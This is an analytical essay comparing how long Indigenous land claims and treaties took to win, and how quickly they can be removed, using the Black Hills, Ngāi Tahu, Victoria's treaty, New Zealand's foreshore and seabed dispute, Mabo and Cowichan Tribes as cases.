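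In March 1978 Congress waived the government's right to rely on the 1942 decision and told the court to consider the claim afresh. In 1979 the court again had to decide whether Congress had simply taken the land in 1877 or had acted as guardian of the tribes' property, exchanging one form of it for another, such as land for money. Congress owed compensation only if it had taken the land. To decide, the judges asked whether Congress had honestly tried to pay the Sioux what the Hills were worth.

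They found that it had not. Congress had offered only food until the Sioux could support themselves, and no one in the records of 1876 and 1877 had suggested that the food was worth as much as the land. The government replied that it had eventually spent at least $43 million on rations, but the judges answered that only Congress's intention at the time mattered. The Commission found nothing to subtract, whereas in the California case the government had been able to subtract about $12 million for past support.

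The court awarded $17.1 million, the value of the Hills in 1877, plus 5 percent annual interest from that year. The Supreme Court upheld the award in 1980, with only Justice William Rehnquist dissenting. Blackmun rejected the objection that Congress had overruled a court, because Congress had only given up a defence and left the judges free to rule either way. Simple interest for 103 years comes to about $88 million. That brings the total to about $105 million, six times what the Sioux would have received if they had not held out for the constitutional claim after 1975.

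How much of the 103 years the Lakota spent waiting depends on whether the 1920 act let the court grant a remedy in the 1923 suit. The Commission and the Court of Claims disagreed on nearly the same point in the 1970s. The Commission held that the judges in 1942 had lacked jurisdiction, while the court held that they had decided the claim.

| Measure | If the 1923 suit could have succeeded | If it could not |
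|---|---|---|
| Loss time, Black Hills only | 3 years (1874 to 1877) | 3 years (1874 to 1877) |
| Waiting time | 47 years (1877 to 1920, 1942 to 1946) | 69 years (1877 to 1946) |
| Proceeding time | 49 years (1923 to 1942, 1950 to 1980) | 30 years (1950 to 1980) |

The remaining years passed after a forum opened and before the claim was filed. The loss time for Lakota land as a whole would be longer, because settlers were already moving onto it before the war of 1866.

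Even the lower proceeding time is twice that of the first California claim, although the Lakota had a ratified treaty and a stronger case. Their claim took longer partly because the government had more to lose and fought harder. Once Congress waived the government's defence in 1978, the remaining rulings took less than three years. Congress could have passed a similar waiver decades earlier.

### What winning did not return

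The ruling left the Black Hills with the United States. The Sioux had won on the ground that Congress took the land in 1877 under its power of eminent domain, which lets a government take property if it pays for it. The courts therefore ordered the government to pay, a century late. The treaty's requirement of signatures from three-quarters of the men could not undo the taking, because the Supreme Court had held in an earlier case, *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock*, that Congress may pass laws that conflict with Indian treaties.

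The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land back, and accepting payment would mean accepting the sale. Weaver, in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians*, puts the unclaimed settlement at more than $2 billion and describes the Sioux as some of the poorest people in the country, so refusing it is a sacrifice.

Congress could return the Black Hills by statute but has not done so. Courts eventually heard the Lakota claim for compensation, but in almost 150 years the claim to the land itself has not come before any tribunal with the power to grant it.

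## Two treaty negotiations: Ngāi Tahu in New Zealand and the treaty in Victoria, Australia

The courts that heard the Lakota claim could award only money. A government that negotiates can also offer land, an apology or a permanent say in how it makes laws. Two negotiations, in New Zealand and Australia, show how long such agreements take to reach and how well they last.

Ngāi Tahu, the Māori tribe whose territory covers most of New Zealand's South Island, began protesting in the late 1840s and settled with the government in 1998. Aboriginal people in the Australian state of Victoria called for a treaty in 2016 and signed one in November 2025. A year later, Victorians elected a government that had promised to repeal it.

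### The purchases of 1844 to 1864

In 1840 Māori chiefs, including seven from the south, signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown. The treaty gave the Crown the right to govern and the sole right to buy Māori land. Māori were to keep their lands, forests and fisheries for as long as they wished. The colonial secretary in London, Lord Normanby, told the first governor not to buy land that Māori needed for their comfort, safety or subsistence.

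Between 1844 and 1864 the Crown bought 34.5 million acres from Ngāi Tahu, more than half of New Zealand, for £14,750, according to the Waitangi Tribunal's *The Ngai Tahu Report 1991* (1991). Stewart Island, the last purchase, accounted for £6,000 of that sum. The Crown paid about a sixteenth of a penny an acre for the rest. In North Canterbury the government sold 30,000 acres for £15,000, and two years later it paid Ngāi Tahu £500 for 1.14 million acres.

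The price was not Ngāi Tahu's main complaint. They saw the money as a token, because they expected to keep enough land to farm alongside the settlers. They also expected to keep using their mahinga kai, the places where they gathered or grew food.

In the largest purchase, in June 1848, a Crown official named Henry Kemp bought 20 million acres from Ngāi Tahu for £2,000. He was instructed to survey the land the tribe would keep before anyone signed, but he did not, and he never visited the block. The Māori text of the deed reserved the tribe's mahinga kai (food-gathering places), which Kemp's English translation rendered only as "plantations".

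The Crown then sent Walter Mantell to mark out the reserves. He took mahinga kai to mean gardens and refused to protect eel weirs because they would obstruct drainage. He also turned down a request for a coast-to-coast strip of land. When he finished, 637 people had 6,359 acres, or about ten acres each. Mantell later admitted to acting with a "high hand" and trying to make the reserves as small as he could. He had also promised schools and hospitals, which the government was slow to provide.

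By 1864 Ngāi Tahu had about 37,500 acres left, roughly a thousandth of what they had owned. Ngāi Tahu's *Claim History* maintains that the Crown had agreed to set aside a tenth of the land for them. The Waitangi Tribunal did not accept that claim for the Otago purchase, where the tribe based it on a governor's proclamation, but it held that the Crown had a duty to leave Ngāi Tahu ample land. The reserves were far smaller than either standard required.

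The loss time was only four years on paper, since the purchases of 1844 and 1848 covered more than half of the land. It was longer in practice because settlers were few at first, and Ngāi Tahu sold them food and went on gathering across much of their old territory. Then sheep farmers fenced the land and turned Ngāi Tahu away. By the 1860s the people on Kemp's block could barely feed themselves.

### A century of inquiries

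Ngāi Tahu complained within months of Kemp's purchase. The chief Matiaha Tiramōrehu made the first formal statement of grievance in 1849, according to Christchurch City Libraries' *Te Kerēme*. He asked for more land at Moeraki so that his people could run sheep and cattle. They had 500 acres, less than six acres each, and Lieutenant-Governor Edward Eyre replied that this was "considerable" for so few people.

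Ngāi Tahu did get hearings. In 1868 the Native Land Court considered what Kemp's deed required and awarded another 5,000 acres, which raised the reserves to 14 acres per person. Parliament then passed an act that made the award final. Ngāi Tahu describe this as the government shutting the courts to them. The Waitangi Tribunal thought the act was mainly meant to correct a technical error, but agreed that it stopped the tribe from testing the deed in court.

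A smaller dispute, over a reserve on the Dunedin waterfront, did reach the higher courts. In 1866 a Ngāi Tahu leader protested that the governor had granted the reserve to the province. The tribe lost in the Court of Appeal and turned to the Privy Council in London, and the premier then offered £5,000 to settle. By 1880 the government had paid another £5,000 in back rent. Ngāi Tahu received more for this one reserve than the Crown had paid for 34 million acres.

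At least 17 committees and commissions considered the larger claim between 1872 and 1920. A royal commission that began work in 1879 questioned people who had witnessed the sales, until the government cut off its funding. In 1887 the judge Alexander Mackay recommended giving Ngāi Tahu about 186,000 acres. Parliament responded by appointing more committees. Mackay investigated again in 1891 and found that half of the tribe had no land and only a tenth had enough.

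Parliament finally provided land in 1906, allocating 142,118 acres to 4,064 people, not all of them Ngāi Tahu. Much of this land was in wet, inaccessible country in the far south-west, and a commission reported in 1914 that people could farm very little of it. The Waitangi Tribunal called the scheme "a cruel hoax". Over roughly the same period, the government bought more than 450,000 acres for European settlers.

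In 1920 another commission estimated what most of Kemp's block had been worth in 1848, added 75 years of interest, and recommended a payment of £354,000. Successive governments took 24 years to act. On 4 December 1944 the native minister ordered a bill that would pay £300,000 over 30 years, and parliament passed it on 15 December, apparently without consulting the tribe. In the act, parliament called the settlement final. In 1973, with the last payment due, a new government extended the payments indefinitely, and its minister of Māori affairs said the 1944 settlement had been neither fair nor final.

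Nearly all of this counts as waiting time, because the commissions could only make recommendations. The court of 1868 is harder to classify. It awarded land, but it considered only the terms of one deed, and parliament did not allow a second attempt. The delay was not due to a lack of evidence, since the tribunal remarked in 1991 that its main findings were similar to those Mackay had reached a century earlier.

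### Twelve years of proceedings

Parliament created the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975 to investigate whether the Crown had breached the principles of the treaty. That year Māori protesters marched the length of the North Island against the loss of their land, and in 1977 and 1978 others occupied Bastion Point in Auckland for 506 days. At first the tribunal could examine only what the Crown did from 1975 onward, but in 1985 parliament let it hear claims going back to 1840.

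Ngāi Tahu filed their claim in August 1986. It began as a short objection to the government's plan to move Crown land into state-owned companies, which would have left less land for any settlement. The claim eventually covered 73 main grievances and more than a hundred smaller ones. The Waitangi Tribunal heard 262 witnesses between August 1987 and October 1989, mostly in the districts where the grievances arose.

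The Crown did not fight the claim as hard as the United States fought over the Black Hills. Its lawyers told their researchers to find out the truth. The lawyers conceded that the reserves had been too small but argued that the 1944 settlement barred any further claim. The tribunal rejected this argument, partly because in 1944 Ngāi Tahu had no right to bring a claim under the treaty.

In 1991 the tribunal found that the Crown had acted "unconscionably and in repeated breach" of the treaty. It did not accept every grievance. For example, it decided that Kemp's deed included a large area between the Canterbury plains and the mountains, which Ngāi Tahu had argued the Crown never bought. At the request of both sides, the tribunal left them to negotiate most of the remedies.

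The Crown suspended the talks in 1994. Ngāi Tahu then won court orders that stopped the Crown from selling land and other assets that a settlement might need. According to Ngāi Tahu, the two sides resumed talks in 1996 after Prime Minister Jim Bolger intervened, and they signed a deed in November 1997. Parliament passed the settlement act in September 1998.

| Measure | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
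| Loss time, most of the land on paper | 1844 to 1848 | 4 years |
| Loss time, all the purchases | 1844 to 1864 | 20 years |
| Waiting time | 1849 to 1985 | 136 years |
| Proceeding time | 1986 to 1998 | 12 years |

The wait before proceedings began was more than eleven times as long as the twelve years of proceedings, and a single amendment ended the wait. Parliament could have set up a similar tribunal at any point in the previous century. Even the twelve years include about two in which the Crown refused to talk.

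The proceedings might have taken longer without the work of earlier generations, though. The royal commission that lost its funding had recorded testimony from people present at the sales, and the tribunal relied on it a century later. A people without such records would have to collect evidence first.

### What Ngāi Tahu recovered

The settlement gave Ngāi Tahu NZ$170 million, an apology, the right to buy certain Crown property, and recognition of their ties to places such as Aoraki, the country's highest mountain. Ngāi Tahu's *Economic Security* puts the tribe's losses at more than $20 billion, so the payment covered less than 1 percent of them. The claimants made that estimate, but even if it is five times too high, the payment covered less than 5 percent of the losses.

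According to Ngāi Tahu's *Quantification of Loss*, the Crown thought that the settlements of the 1940s only needed updating, while the tribe's negotiators wanted the payment to reflect the value of what Ngāi Tahu had lost, although they knew they would never get all of it back. The Crown had also capped spending on all Māori claims at $1 billion, according to Ngāi Tahu's *Relativity Mechanism*. The negotiators therefore asked whether the offer was enough to rebuild the tribe's economic base, and decided that it was. Ngāi Tahu now own fishing, tourism and property businesses, whose profits pay for social programmes.

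Ngāi Tahu also protected themselves against settling too early. Under one clause, the Crown must keep the real value of their settlement at 16.1 percent of the total for all tribes. *Ngāi Tahu* (2025), published by Te Tari Whakatau, the government office that handles treaty settlements, lists top-up payments of $68.5 million in 2012, $180 million in 2017 and $96.5 million in 2022, which total about twice the original sum. Ngāi Tahu and the Crown have disagreed over how to calculate the total for all tribes, and have taken some of these disputes to arbitration.

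### Victoria's treaty

Britain never made a treaty with Aboriginal people in Australia. In 1835 the settler John Batman made a private one with Aboriginal elders near what is now Melbourne, but the governor declared it void within three months.

The modern process began in February 2016, when the Victorian government called a meeting to ask Aboriginal people about self-determination and a national plan for constitutional recognition. Those at the meeting said they wanted a treaty (Hobbs and Larkin 2022). The minister for Aboriginal affairs responded favourably almost immediately, though Aboriginal people had been asking for a different relationship with government for generations.

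No existing body could negotiate for all of Victoria's Aboriginal peoples. Parliament passed a law in 2018 to create a treaty process, and Aboriginal voters elected the First Peoples' Assembly in 2019. A 2022 law provided for an independent umpire, the Treaty Authority. From 2021 to 2025, the truth-telling Yoorrook Justice Commission gathered evidence about the effects of colonisation.

Formal negotiations lasted only from November 2024 to September 2025. ABlawg (2025), a law blog at the University of Calgary, attributes this speed partly to the decade of preparation and partly to politics. The state opposition did not support the treaty process, and an election was due in November 2026. Both negotiating parties wanted an agreement well before the election so that it would be harder to undo.

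The proceeding time is therefore ten months counting only the talks, or nearly ten years including the preparation. The longer figure is probably fairer. Hobbs (2025), in *Victoria’s groundbreaking treaty could reshape Australia’s relationship with First Peoples*, considers the preparation vital because it built the necessary institutions and gave the government time to understand what a treaty would mean in practice. A determined government could probably have built the institutions sooner, but it is less clear that officials could have changed their thinking much faster.

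The two sides signed the treaty in November 2025. It mainly gave Aboriginal people more standing in government. The Statewide Treaty Act created a representative body, Gellung Warl, which includes the elected assembly, a monitor of government performance and a permanent truth-telling body. SBS, a public broadcaster, explained when the bill was before parliament that the government would have to consult the assembly on laws and policies that affect First Peoples. Aboriginal voters chose Gellung Warl's members in April 2026.

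### The promised repeal

The opposition, a coalition of the Liberal and National parties, first supported a state treaty but later withdrew its support, according to SBS's *'It’s the beginning'*. In October 2025, before the treaty was signed, the coalition promised to introduce a repeal bill within 100 days of taking office (National Indigenous Times, *Victorian Opposition vows to scrap Treaty within 100 days if elected*). It won the election of 28 November 2026 by a landslide. The next day, Gellung Warl (2026) described itself as "only seven months old".

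The new premier, Jess Wilson, confirmed the plan the day after she took office (Brennan, 2026, *New Vic Premier removes Indigenous flags from briefing room*). She argues that repeal will save $1 billion over ten years and that her government will concentrate on health, education and justice for Indigenous Victorians. The figure excludes the cost of a new department, First Nations Victoria. In opposition, her party also proposed an unelected advisory body.

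The treaty gets its legal force from the Statewide Treaty Act, an ordinary statute that parliament can repeal by a majority in each house, without the consent of the Aboriginal side. After repeal, the signed agreement would still exist, but the government would no longer have a statutory duty to follow it. Native title, the right to land that Australian courts recognise, does not depend on the treaty.

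Repealing that one act would not dismantle every treaty institution, because others depend on separate acts and agreements, as the legal scholar Harry Hobbs explains in the Australian Human Rights Institute's *The new Victorian government has vowed to repeal the First Nations Treaty*. The Treaty Authority has its own legislation. The Self-Determination Fund, which supports Aboriginal groups in negotiations, is a charitable trust designed to last in perpetuity. A government could stop giving the fund new money, but taking back what it already holds would probably be harder.

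In *Jess Wilson plans to repeal the Treaty* (2026), the lawyer Jabri Markwell suggests several ways to challenge a repeal in court. The most important relies on the federal Racial Discrimination Act, which overrides any state law that conflicts with it. She argues that abolishing the treaty bodies could impair Aboriginal people's right to self-determination and their rights in areas such as health and housing. She also argues that a policy that ignores the particular harms Aboriginal people have suffered may be indirect discrimination, and that claims may be possible under laws against racial hatred. She expects the government to reply that its aim is to save money and that courts should stay out of policy.

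No court has tested these arguments against a treaty repeal. The main one is vulnerable because the government could say that repeal removes a special arrangement and leaves Aboriginal people with the same rights as other Victorians, who have no elected assembly of their own. Jabri Markwell's answer draws partly on the United Nations declaration on Indigenous rights, and she acknowledges that some of her case may depend on Australian courts applying it. A lawsuit based on these arguments might delay repeal but seems unlikely to prevent it.

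On 5 December 2026, repeal was still only a plan, and Gellung Warl was still operating. It had invited Wilson to meet. When reporters asked whether she would, she said she had "plenty of meetings" in the coming weeks. She had promised to introduce a bill within her first 100 days, which end in early March 2027, but not to pass it by then. Brennan (2026) reports in *Victoria's apology to First Peoples vanishes from Premier's website* that the state's apology, which the previous premier delivered in parliament a year earlier, had already gone from the site.

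Two other Australian governments had already abandoned treaty processes soon after winning elections. Queensland's new government took office after the October 2024 election and moved the next month to repeal the state's Path to Treaty Act and end its truth-telling inquiry, according to *Queensland government shuts down truth-telling Inquiry in 'extraordinary act'* (Brennan, 2024). The Northern Territory's new government also withdrew from its treaty process, according to ABlawg.

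### New Zealand's foreshore and seabed

Parliaments can also override protections that come from courts. In 1997 several Māori tribes asked the Māori Land Court to recognise their customary rights to the foreshore and seabed of the Marlborough Sounds, at the top of the South Island. In June 2003 the Court of Appeal ruled that the land court could hear the claim, but it did not decide whether the tribes owned any of the foreshore or seabed.

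The government announced within days that it would legislate. Thousands of Māori marched on parliament in May 2004, but in November, 17 months after the ruling, parliament passed the Foreshore and Seabed Act. The Act gave the Crown ownership of most of the area and took away the right to be heard in court, which the tribes had spent six years establishing.

In 2011 a new government replaced the act and let Māori go to court again, although they had to show that they had used and occupied an area exclusively since 1840. This change came after seven years, far less than the century that Ngāi Tahu waited, but the tribes regained a narrower right than the one they might have established in 2003.

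### Why removal is faster

| Protection | Time to gain it | Time to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria's treaty | Nearly 10 years (2016 to 2025) | Repeal planned within about 16 months of signing |
| Right to claim the foreshore in court | 6 years (1997 to 2003) | 17 months (2003 to 2004) |
| Ngāi Tahu settlement | 12 years of proceedings, after 136 of waiting | Still in force after 28 years |

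The figure for Victoria holds only if a repeal bill passes by March 2027. The table also makes removal look somewhat easier than it is, because an opposition may need years to win office. Even so, the difference is large. Aboriginal Victorians had to create a representative body, agree on terms with the government and get legislation through parliament to gain a treaty, while a new government needs only legislation to remove it. Parliaments can legislate quickly, as New Zealand's did in 1944.

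The Ngāi Tahu settlement has lasted without constitutional protection. New Zealand's parliament could repeal the settlement act by a simple majority, just as Victoria's could repeal the treaty. But to undo the settlement, a government would have to confiscate private assets, because Ngāi Tahu received money and property and have since turned them into businesses. Gellung Warl depends on a statute for its existence and powers, which Victoria's parliament can take away without seizing anything.

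Political support probably matters as much. New Zealand governments of both main parties have kept the Ngāi Tahu settlement, while only one side of politics supported Victoria's treaty by the time of the talks. The Victorian negotiators hurried because they thought the other side might win office, and waiting until it did would not have got them a better result. They secured a treaty by moving quickly, but they did not have time to win over the people who could repeal it.

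## Two land cases in court: Mabo in Australia and Cowichan Tribes in Canada

Defenders of Victoria's treaty could use the federal Racial Discrimination Act against a repeal. The Act stopped an Australian state once before, in 1988, when it blocked a Queensland statute meant to end a lawsuit over three small islands. Four years later the islanders won that lawsuit, *Mabo v Queensland*, and Australian law recognised for the first time that Indigenous people could hold land under their own customs.

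The Mabo case took ten years. Canada's courts had already accepted Indigenous land rights when the Cowichan of British Columbia filed a claim in 2014, but the ruling still took more than eleven years, and all parties have appealed.

### The annexation of the Murray Islands

The Murray Islands lie in the Torres Strait, between Queensland and New Guinea, and cover about nine square kilometres. Justice Gerard Brennan recounts their history in the High Court of Australia's *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992). The Meriam people, who numbered between 400 and 1,000, lived there by gardening and fishing. Individuals and families owned the land and used particular trees and rocks to mark its boundaries.

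Queensland annexed the islands on 1 August 1879, mainly to control the strait and its pearl-shell fishery. It apparently did not want the land. In 1882 it reserved the main island for the Meriam, and soon afterwards it removed trespassers at their request. An official reported that year that the islanders would rent small plots to outsiders but would not sell at any price. Missionaries, officials and fishermen came and went, but no permanent settler population arrived.

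In practice, the Meriam never lost most of their land. But Queensland later argued in court that the Crown had become the owner of all of it on the day of annexation, and that the Meriam had needed the Crown's consent to live there ever since. On that view, the Meriam lost ownership of all their land in a single day without knowing it.

Queensland's argument went back to the doctrine of terra nullius, Latin for "land belonging to no one". European states used it to decide which of them could claim a territory. A state could acquire empty land simply by occupying it, and the Europeans stretched this rule to cover inhabited land whose people they considered too primitive to have a government. English judges then built on the doctrine in three steps:

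1. In a conquered country the existing laws stayed in force until the conqueror changed them. Australia was supposed to have had no laws, so English law arrived with the first colonists and applied to everyone.
2. Under English law, all land is ultimately held from the Crown.
3. Since the law recognised no earlier owners, the Crown owned outright any land it had not yet granted to someone. A New South Wales court reached this conclusion in 1847, on the ground that there was "no other proprietor".

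The Yolngu people of the Northern Territory challenged the doctrine before the Meriam did. In 1971 Justice Richard Blackburn found that they had a "subtle and elaborate system" of law. But he held that, whatever the evidence showed, he had to follow an 1889 ruling by the Privy Council in London that New South Wales had no settled law when the British arrived.

The Yolngu's barrister chose not to appeal. According to *Mabo and others* (Keon-Cohen, 2013), he feared that the High Court's judges at the time would confirm the doctrine and make it harder to overturn. Bryan Keon-Cohen was one of the Meriam's barristers. If his account is right, part of the delay before 1982 had a cause that was absent from the California and Lakota cases. Claimants could go to a court with the power to change the law, but one who went too early might have lost on behalf of every Indigenous group in the country.

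### Ten years of litigation

Eddie Mabo, a Meriam man who lived on the mainland in Townsville, met lawyers at a land rights conference there in September 1981. He and four other islanders filed their claim in the High Court on 20 May 1982.

The plaintiffs had started their case in Australia's highest court, but it still needed a trial to establish who owned what under Meriam custom. The two sides tried and failed to agree on the facts, so early in 1986 the chief justice sent the factual questions to the Supreme Court of Queensland.

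By then Queensland's parliament had tried to end the case. In 1985 it passed the Queensland Coast Islands Declaratory Act, which purported to extinguish any native rights to the islands retroactively from 1879, without compensation. If valid, the act would have left the plaintiffs with nothing to claim. They argued that it conflicted with the Racial Discrimination Act of 1975, and in 1988 the High Court agreed by four votes to three. The majority objected that Queensland had taken away the Meriam people's property rights and left everyone else's alone. If one of the four had voted the other way, the case would have ended after six years without any court deciding whether the rights had existed. If Queensland had passed the same act before 1975, no federal law would have stopped it.

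Justice Martin Moynihan of the Queensland court heard most of the evidence in 1989, in Brisbane and on Murray Island. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Mabo decision*, 33 Meriam people gave evidence, which ran to 4,000 pages of transcript. Keon-Cohen thinks the case might have been impossible without the airstrip the government built on the island in 1978. Before that, visitors depended on a barge that the state's Aboriginal affairs department controlled.

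The same department opposed the claim throughout. One of its officers persuaded two of the plaintiffs, his brothers Sam and Dave Passi, to withdraw. Keon-Cohen regards this as a serious contempt of court. Dave Passi later rejoined the case, although Queensland objected.

Moynihan delivered his findings late in 1990. He largely accepted the evidence of Dave Passi and James Rice about their land, but he rejected all of Mabo's own claims because he did not believe that Mabo's uncle had adopted him under Meriam custom and left him his land. Mabo's lawyers advised him not to appeal, since they had no money for it and an appeal might have delayed the main case for years. He agreed, and the case went ahead on the other two men's claims.

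The plaintiffs' lawyers filed six volumes of written argument in April 1991, according to *Plaintiffs' final submissions*, and the High Court heard the parties for four days at the end of May. Until then, the plaintiffs had claimed 46 separate areas of land and sea for themselves and their families. After some of the judges raised this, the lawyers rewrote the claim overnight as a single claim by the whole community, nine years after filing it. *The Mabo Litigation* reproduces parts of the new draft. The judges never ruled on whether to allow the change, but their final order referred only to the Meriam people as a whole.

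The High Court took a year to decide, and upheld the claim on 3 June 1992. Three of the five people who had filed it had died by then: Mabo's aunt, Celuia Mapo Salee, in 1985, before the trial; Sam Passi in 1990; and Mabo himself, of cancer, in January 1992.

### What the High Court decided

Six of the seven judges ruled for the Meriam. Brennan, who wrote the leading opinion, accepted much of Queensland's argument. He agreed that the Crown had acquired sovereignty over the islands in 1879 and that no Australian court could question that. Sovereignty also gave the Crown an ultimate title to the land, which allowed it to grant the land to people.

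Brennan rejected only the final step, from ultimate title to outright ownership. The Crown could own all the land outright only if nobody owned it already. Judges had assumed that nobody did because they ranked Indigenous people too low to have property. Brennan held that this view was factually false and a discriminatory basis for law.

Native title survived the Crown's arrival. It is a right to land that comes from a people's prior occupation and law and that the settler state's courts recognise. Its content depends on the customs of the people who hold it, so it can differ between groups. It entitled the Meriam, as against the whole world, to possess, occupy, use and enjoy nearly all the islands.

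Native title is weaker than ordinary ownership, though. The Crown can extinguish it by granting the land to someone else on terms inconsistent with native title. Four of the seven judges held that the Crown owed no damages for doing this, except where the Racial Discrimination Act applied. By 1992 governments had been granting land for two centuries, and those grants had already extinguished native title over most farms and towns.

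The judges could have written a much narrower decision, making an exception for the Meriam, who were settled gardeners and had never left their land, without changing the law on the mainland. Brennan refused. Queensland had relied on a rule about every settled colony, so he had to decide whether that rule was correct. An exception would also have ranked the Meriam above Aboriginal peoples on a scale of social organisation, which was the reasoning he objected to.

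The rule was also part of the common law, the law that judges develop through their decisions. The High Court is the final authority on the common law throughout Australia. A series of statutes, the last in 1986, had ended appeals to London. One judgment about nine square kilometres therefore overturned a doctrine that had stood across the continent for 204 years, according to the Australian Dictionary of Biography.

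### What parliament added and took back

In 1993 the federal parliament passed the Native Title Act, which let Indigenous people anywhere in Australia claim land that governments had not granted to others. Claimants had won more than five hundred cases by 2022. Through these cases and the return of land under older statutes, Indigenous people now have recognised rights or interests in 40 percent of the country. Those rights vary widely, and in many places they fall well short of exclusive possession.

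The act also protected other landholders by validating government grants made since 1975 that might have been void under the Racial Discrimination Act, while giving native title holders a right to compensation. In 1998 parliament confirmed that many kinds of grant and lease had permanently extinguished native title, and it narrowed claimants' right to negotiate over mining and other projects on their land. Kent McNeil, a legal scholar, complains of the "legislative distortion" of Brennan's judgment in the title of his chapter for AIATSIS's *Limits of Change*.

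Even so, parliament did not restore terra nullius. Queensland had tried to abolish the Meriam's rights before any court had recognised them. Abolishing them became much harder, politically and legally, after the 1992 ruling.

### The Cowichan claim

The Cowichan Nation, or Quw'utsun, live mainly on Vancouver Island. In summer their ancestors crossed to the mainland to fish from Tl'uqtinus, a village on the south arm of the Fraser River in what is now Richmond, a city next to Vancouver. The Cowichan say they lost the village in the 1870s (Depner, 2026, *Attorney General Sharma says B.C. supports company's request to reopen Cowichan case*).

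The Cowichan sued on 14 March 2014, according to the trial judge, Justice Barbara Young, who gives the dates of each stage in the Supreme Court of British Columbia's *Cowichan Tribes v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2026). The Cowichan's chief, Cindy Daniels, told her that the nation had tried for almost 150 years to resolve the claim and that others had blocked it at every turn. Not all of that was strictly waiting time, because Canada's Supreme Court had accepted in 1973 that Aboriginal title, the Canadian name for native title, could exist. But the court first declared title to a particular area in June 2014, three months after the Cowichan sued, when the Tsilhqot'in people of British Columbia won their case.

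The *Tsilhqot'in* ruling also confirmed that a people claiming land must prove that their ancestors occupied it when the Crown asserted sovereignty, which in British Columbia was in 1846. Their ancestors must have used the land enough to count as occupying it, and must have had the intention and ability to keep others out. If the people use their present occupation as evidence of past occupation, they must also show continuity between the two.

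The Cowichan therefore had to show who controlled one stretch of riverbank almost 170 years before they sued. Unlike the Meriam, they could not simply point to people still living there. The trial record included oral history, expert testimony, ethnographic reports and thousands of historical documents, according to Mondaq's *Aboriginal Title Affirmed In Cowichan Tribes v. Canada*.

A claim like this needs several kinds of evidence because each has gaps. Archaeologists can establish that people lived at a site, but the remains may not reveal which people. Oral history can supply the families' names but usually lacks dates. Colonial officials and traders dated their records, but they wrote as outsiders and sometimes wanted the land. At Tl'uqtinus these sources could support each other. Even consultants working for a local landfill company concluded in 2019 that the company's property overlapped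 with the Cowichan's old village site.

More than five years passed before the trial began. The Cowichan first sued the federal and provincial governments. The City of Richmond joined as a defendant in November 2014, the port authority and the Musqueam Indian Band in January 2016, and the Tsawwassen First Nation in September 2016. The Musqueam and Tsawwassen are Indigenous communities with their own interests along the river.

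In 2017 the federal government asked the court to make the Cowichan or the province give formal notice to private landowners in the area. The court declined because the Cowichan were not trying to invalidate private titles (BLG 2026). The defendants could still tell the landowners informally.

The trial ran from September 2019 to November 2023 and took 513 days, roughly half the working days in that period. Hickling (2026), in *Case Comment*, counts 86 lawyers. Young then spent 21 months on her 863-page judgment.

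On 7 August 2025, after the case had been in court for eleven years, Young ruled that the Cowichan held title to part of the area and had a right to fish the river for food. Seaman's *The Cowichan decision confirms Aboriginal title in an urban area* puts their claim at about 1,846 acres, and Wikipedia's *Cowichan Tribes v. Canada* puts the area they won at about 732 acres. Young declared most of the federal and city titles in that area invalid. She left private titles in place, but found that the Crown had unjustifiably infringed the Cowichan's title when it granted the land. She also found that the province must negotiate with the Cowichan in good faith about how the two kinds of title can coexist.

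### The attempt to reopen the trial, and the appeals

The area's largest private landowner, Montrose, then asked Young to reopen the trial. Its chief executive said a lender had backed out of financing a new warehouse because of the ruling and that a prospective tenant had broken off talks. The company told reporters it did not have time for an appeal lasting years. The city, the port authority and both governments consented to its request.

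Young refused on 29 June 2026, finding that Montrose had known about the Cowichan's claim since at least 2016 and could have applied to join the case. According to *B.C. landowner loses bid to reopen landmark Cowichan Aboriginal title case* (The Canadian Press, 2026), she reasoned that if she let Montrose in now, other landowners might follow, and people in future cases might wait to see who won before deciding whether to take part. Even this side dispute, with two days of hearings, took five months from filing to decision.

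Montrose's complaint may still matter on appeal. In 2025 the New Brunswick Court of Appeal held that a judge could not declare Aboriginal title over private land after the owners were removed from the case. British Columbia's judges do not have to follow that decision, but they may find it persuasive. Leaving out the landowners kept the Cowichan trial from becoming even longer but gave the other side an argument for overturning the result.

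All the parties have appealed, including the Cowichan, who won less than half of the land they claimed. When Young ruled in June, the court had not yet entered its final order from the trial. JFK Law's *Cowichan Tribes* (2025) warned that the appeals could take several years.

The law may also change in the meantime. In October 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear a case about the Nuchatlaht First Nation's claim to part of Nootka Island, off Vancouver Island. The trial judge had recognised title to only parts of the area, and in April an appeal court criticised his boundary as arbitrary (The Canadian Press' *Supreme Court of Canada to hear appeal of First Nation’s Nootka Island* (2026)). The Supreme Court's view of how judges should draw such boundaries could affect how much land the Cowichan keep.

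### Where the years went

| Stage | Mabo | Cowichan |
|---|---|---|
| Pleading and preparation | Nearly 4 years (May 1982 to early 1986) | 5½ years (March 2014 to September 2019) |
| Evidence and trial | Nearly 5 years (early 1986 to late 1990) | Just over 4 years (September 2019 to November 2023) |
| Final legal argument | About 5 months (early 1991 to May 1991) | Included in the trial |
| Judgment | 1 year (to June 1992) | 21 months (to August 2025) |
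| Appeal | None, since the High Court is the highest court | 16 months so far |
| Proceeding time | 10 years | 12 years and 9 months so far |

The stages overlap somewhat, because lawyers collect evidence while they are still arguing over pleadings. The second row for Mabo also includes the fight over the 1985 act. The Cowichan case has already lasted longer than Mabo, though it would have to run into the 2040s to match even the lower figure for the Black Hills.

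The Cowichan case was no quicker than Mabo, although the Cowichan did not have to persuade anyone that Aboriginal title existed in law. Oral argument on that question took only four days in Mabo. Most of that case's ten years went on establishing facts about particular gardens and overcoming Queensland's resistance, and a precedent does little to shorten either. Keon-Cohen recalls that Queensland never offered to negotiate.

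The principles in the Cowichan case were also less settled than they looked. It was the first Aboriginal title claim decided in an urban area with privately owned land, so Young had to work out how two kinds of title could apply to the same land. She described many of the issues as novel (Khan, 2025, *Cowichan Nation descendants successful in land claims in ‘longest trial’ in Canada*). The land was worth far more to other people than the Murray Islands had ever been, and six defendants had their own interests to protect.

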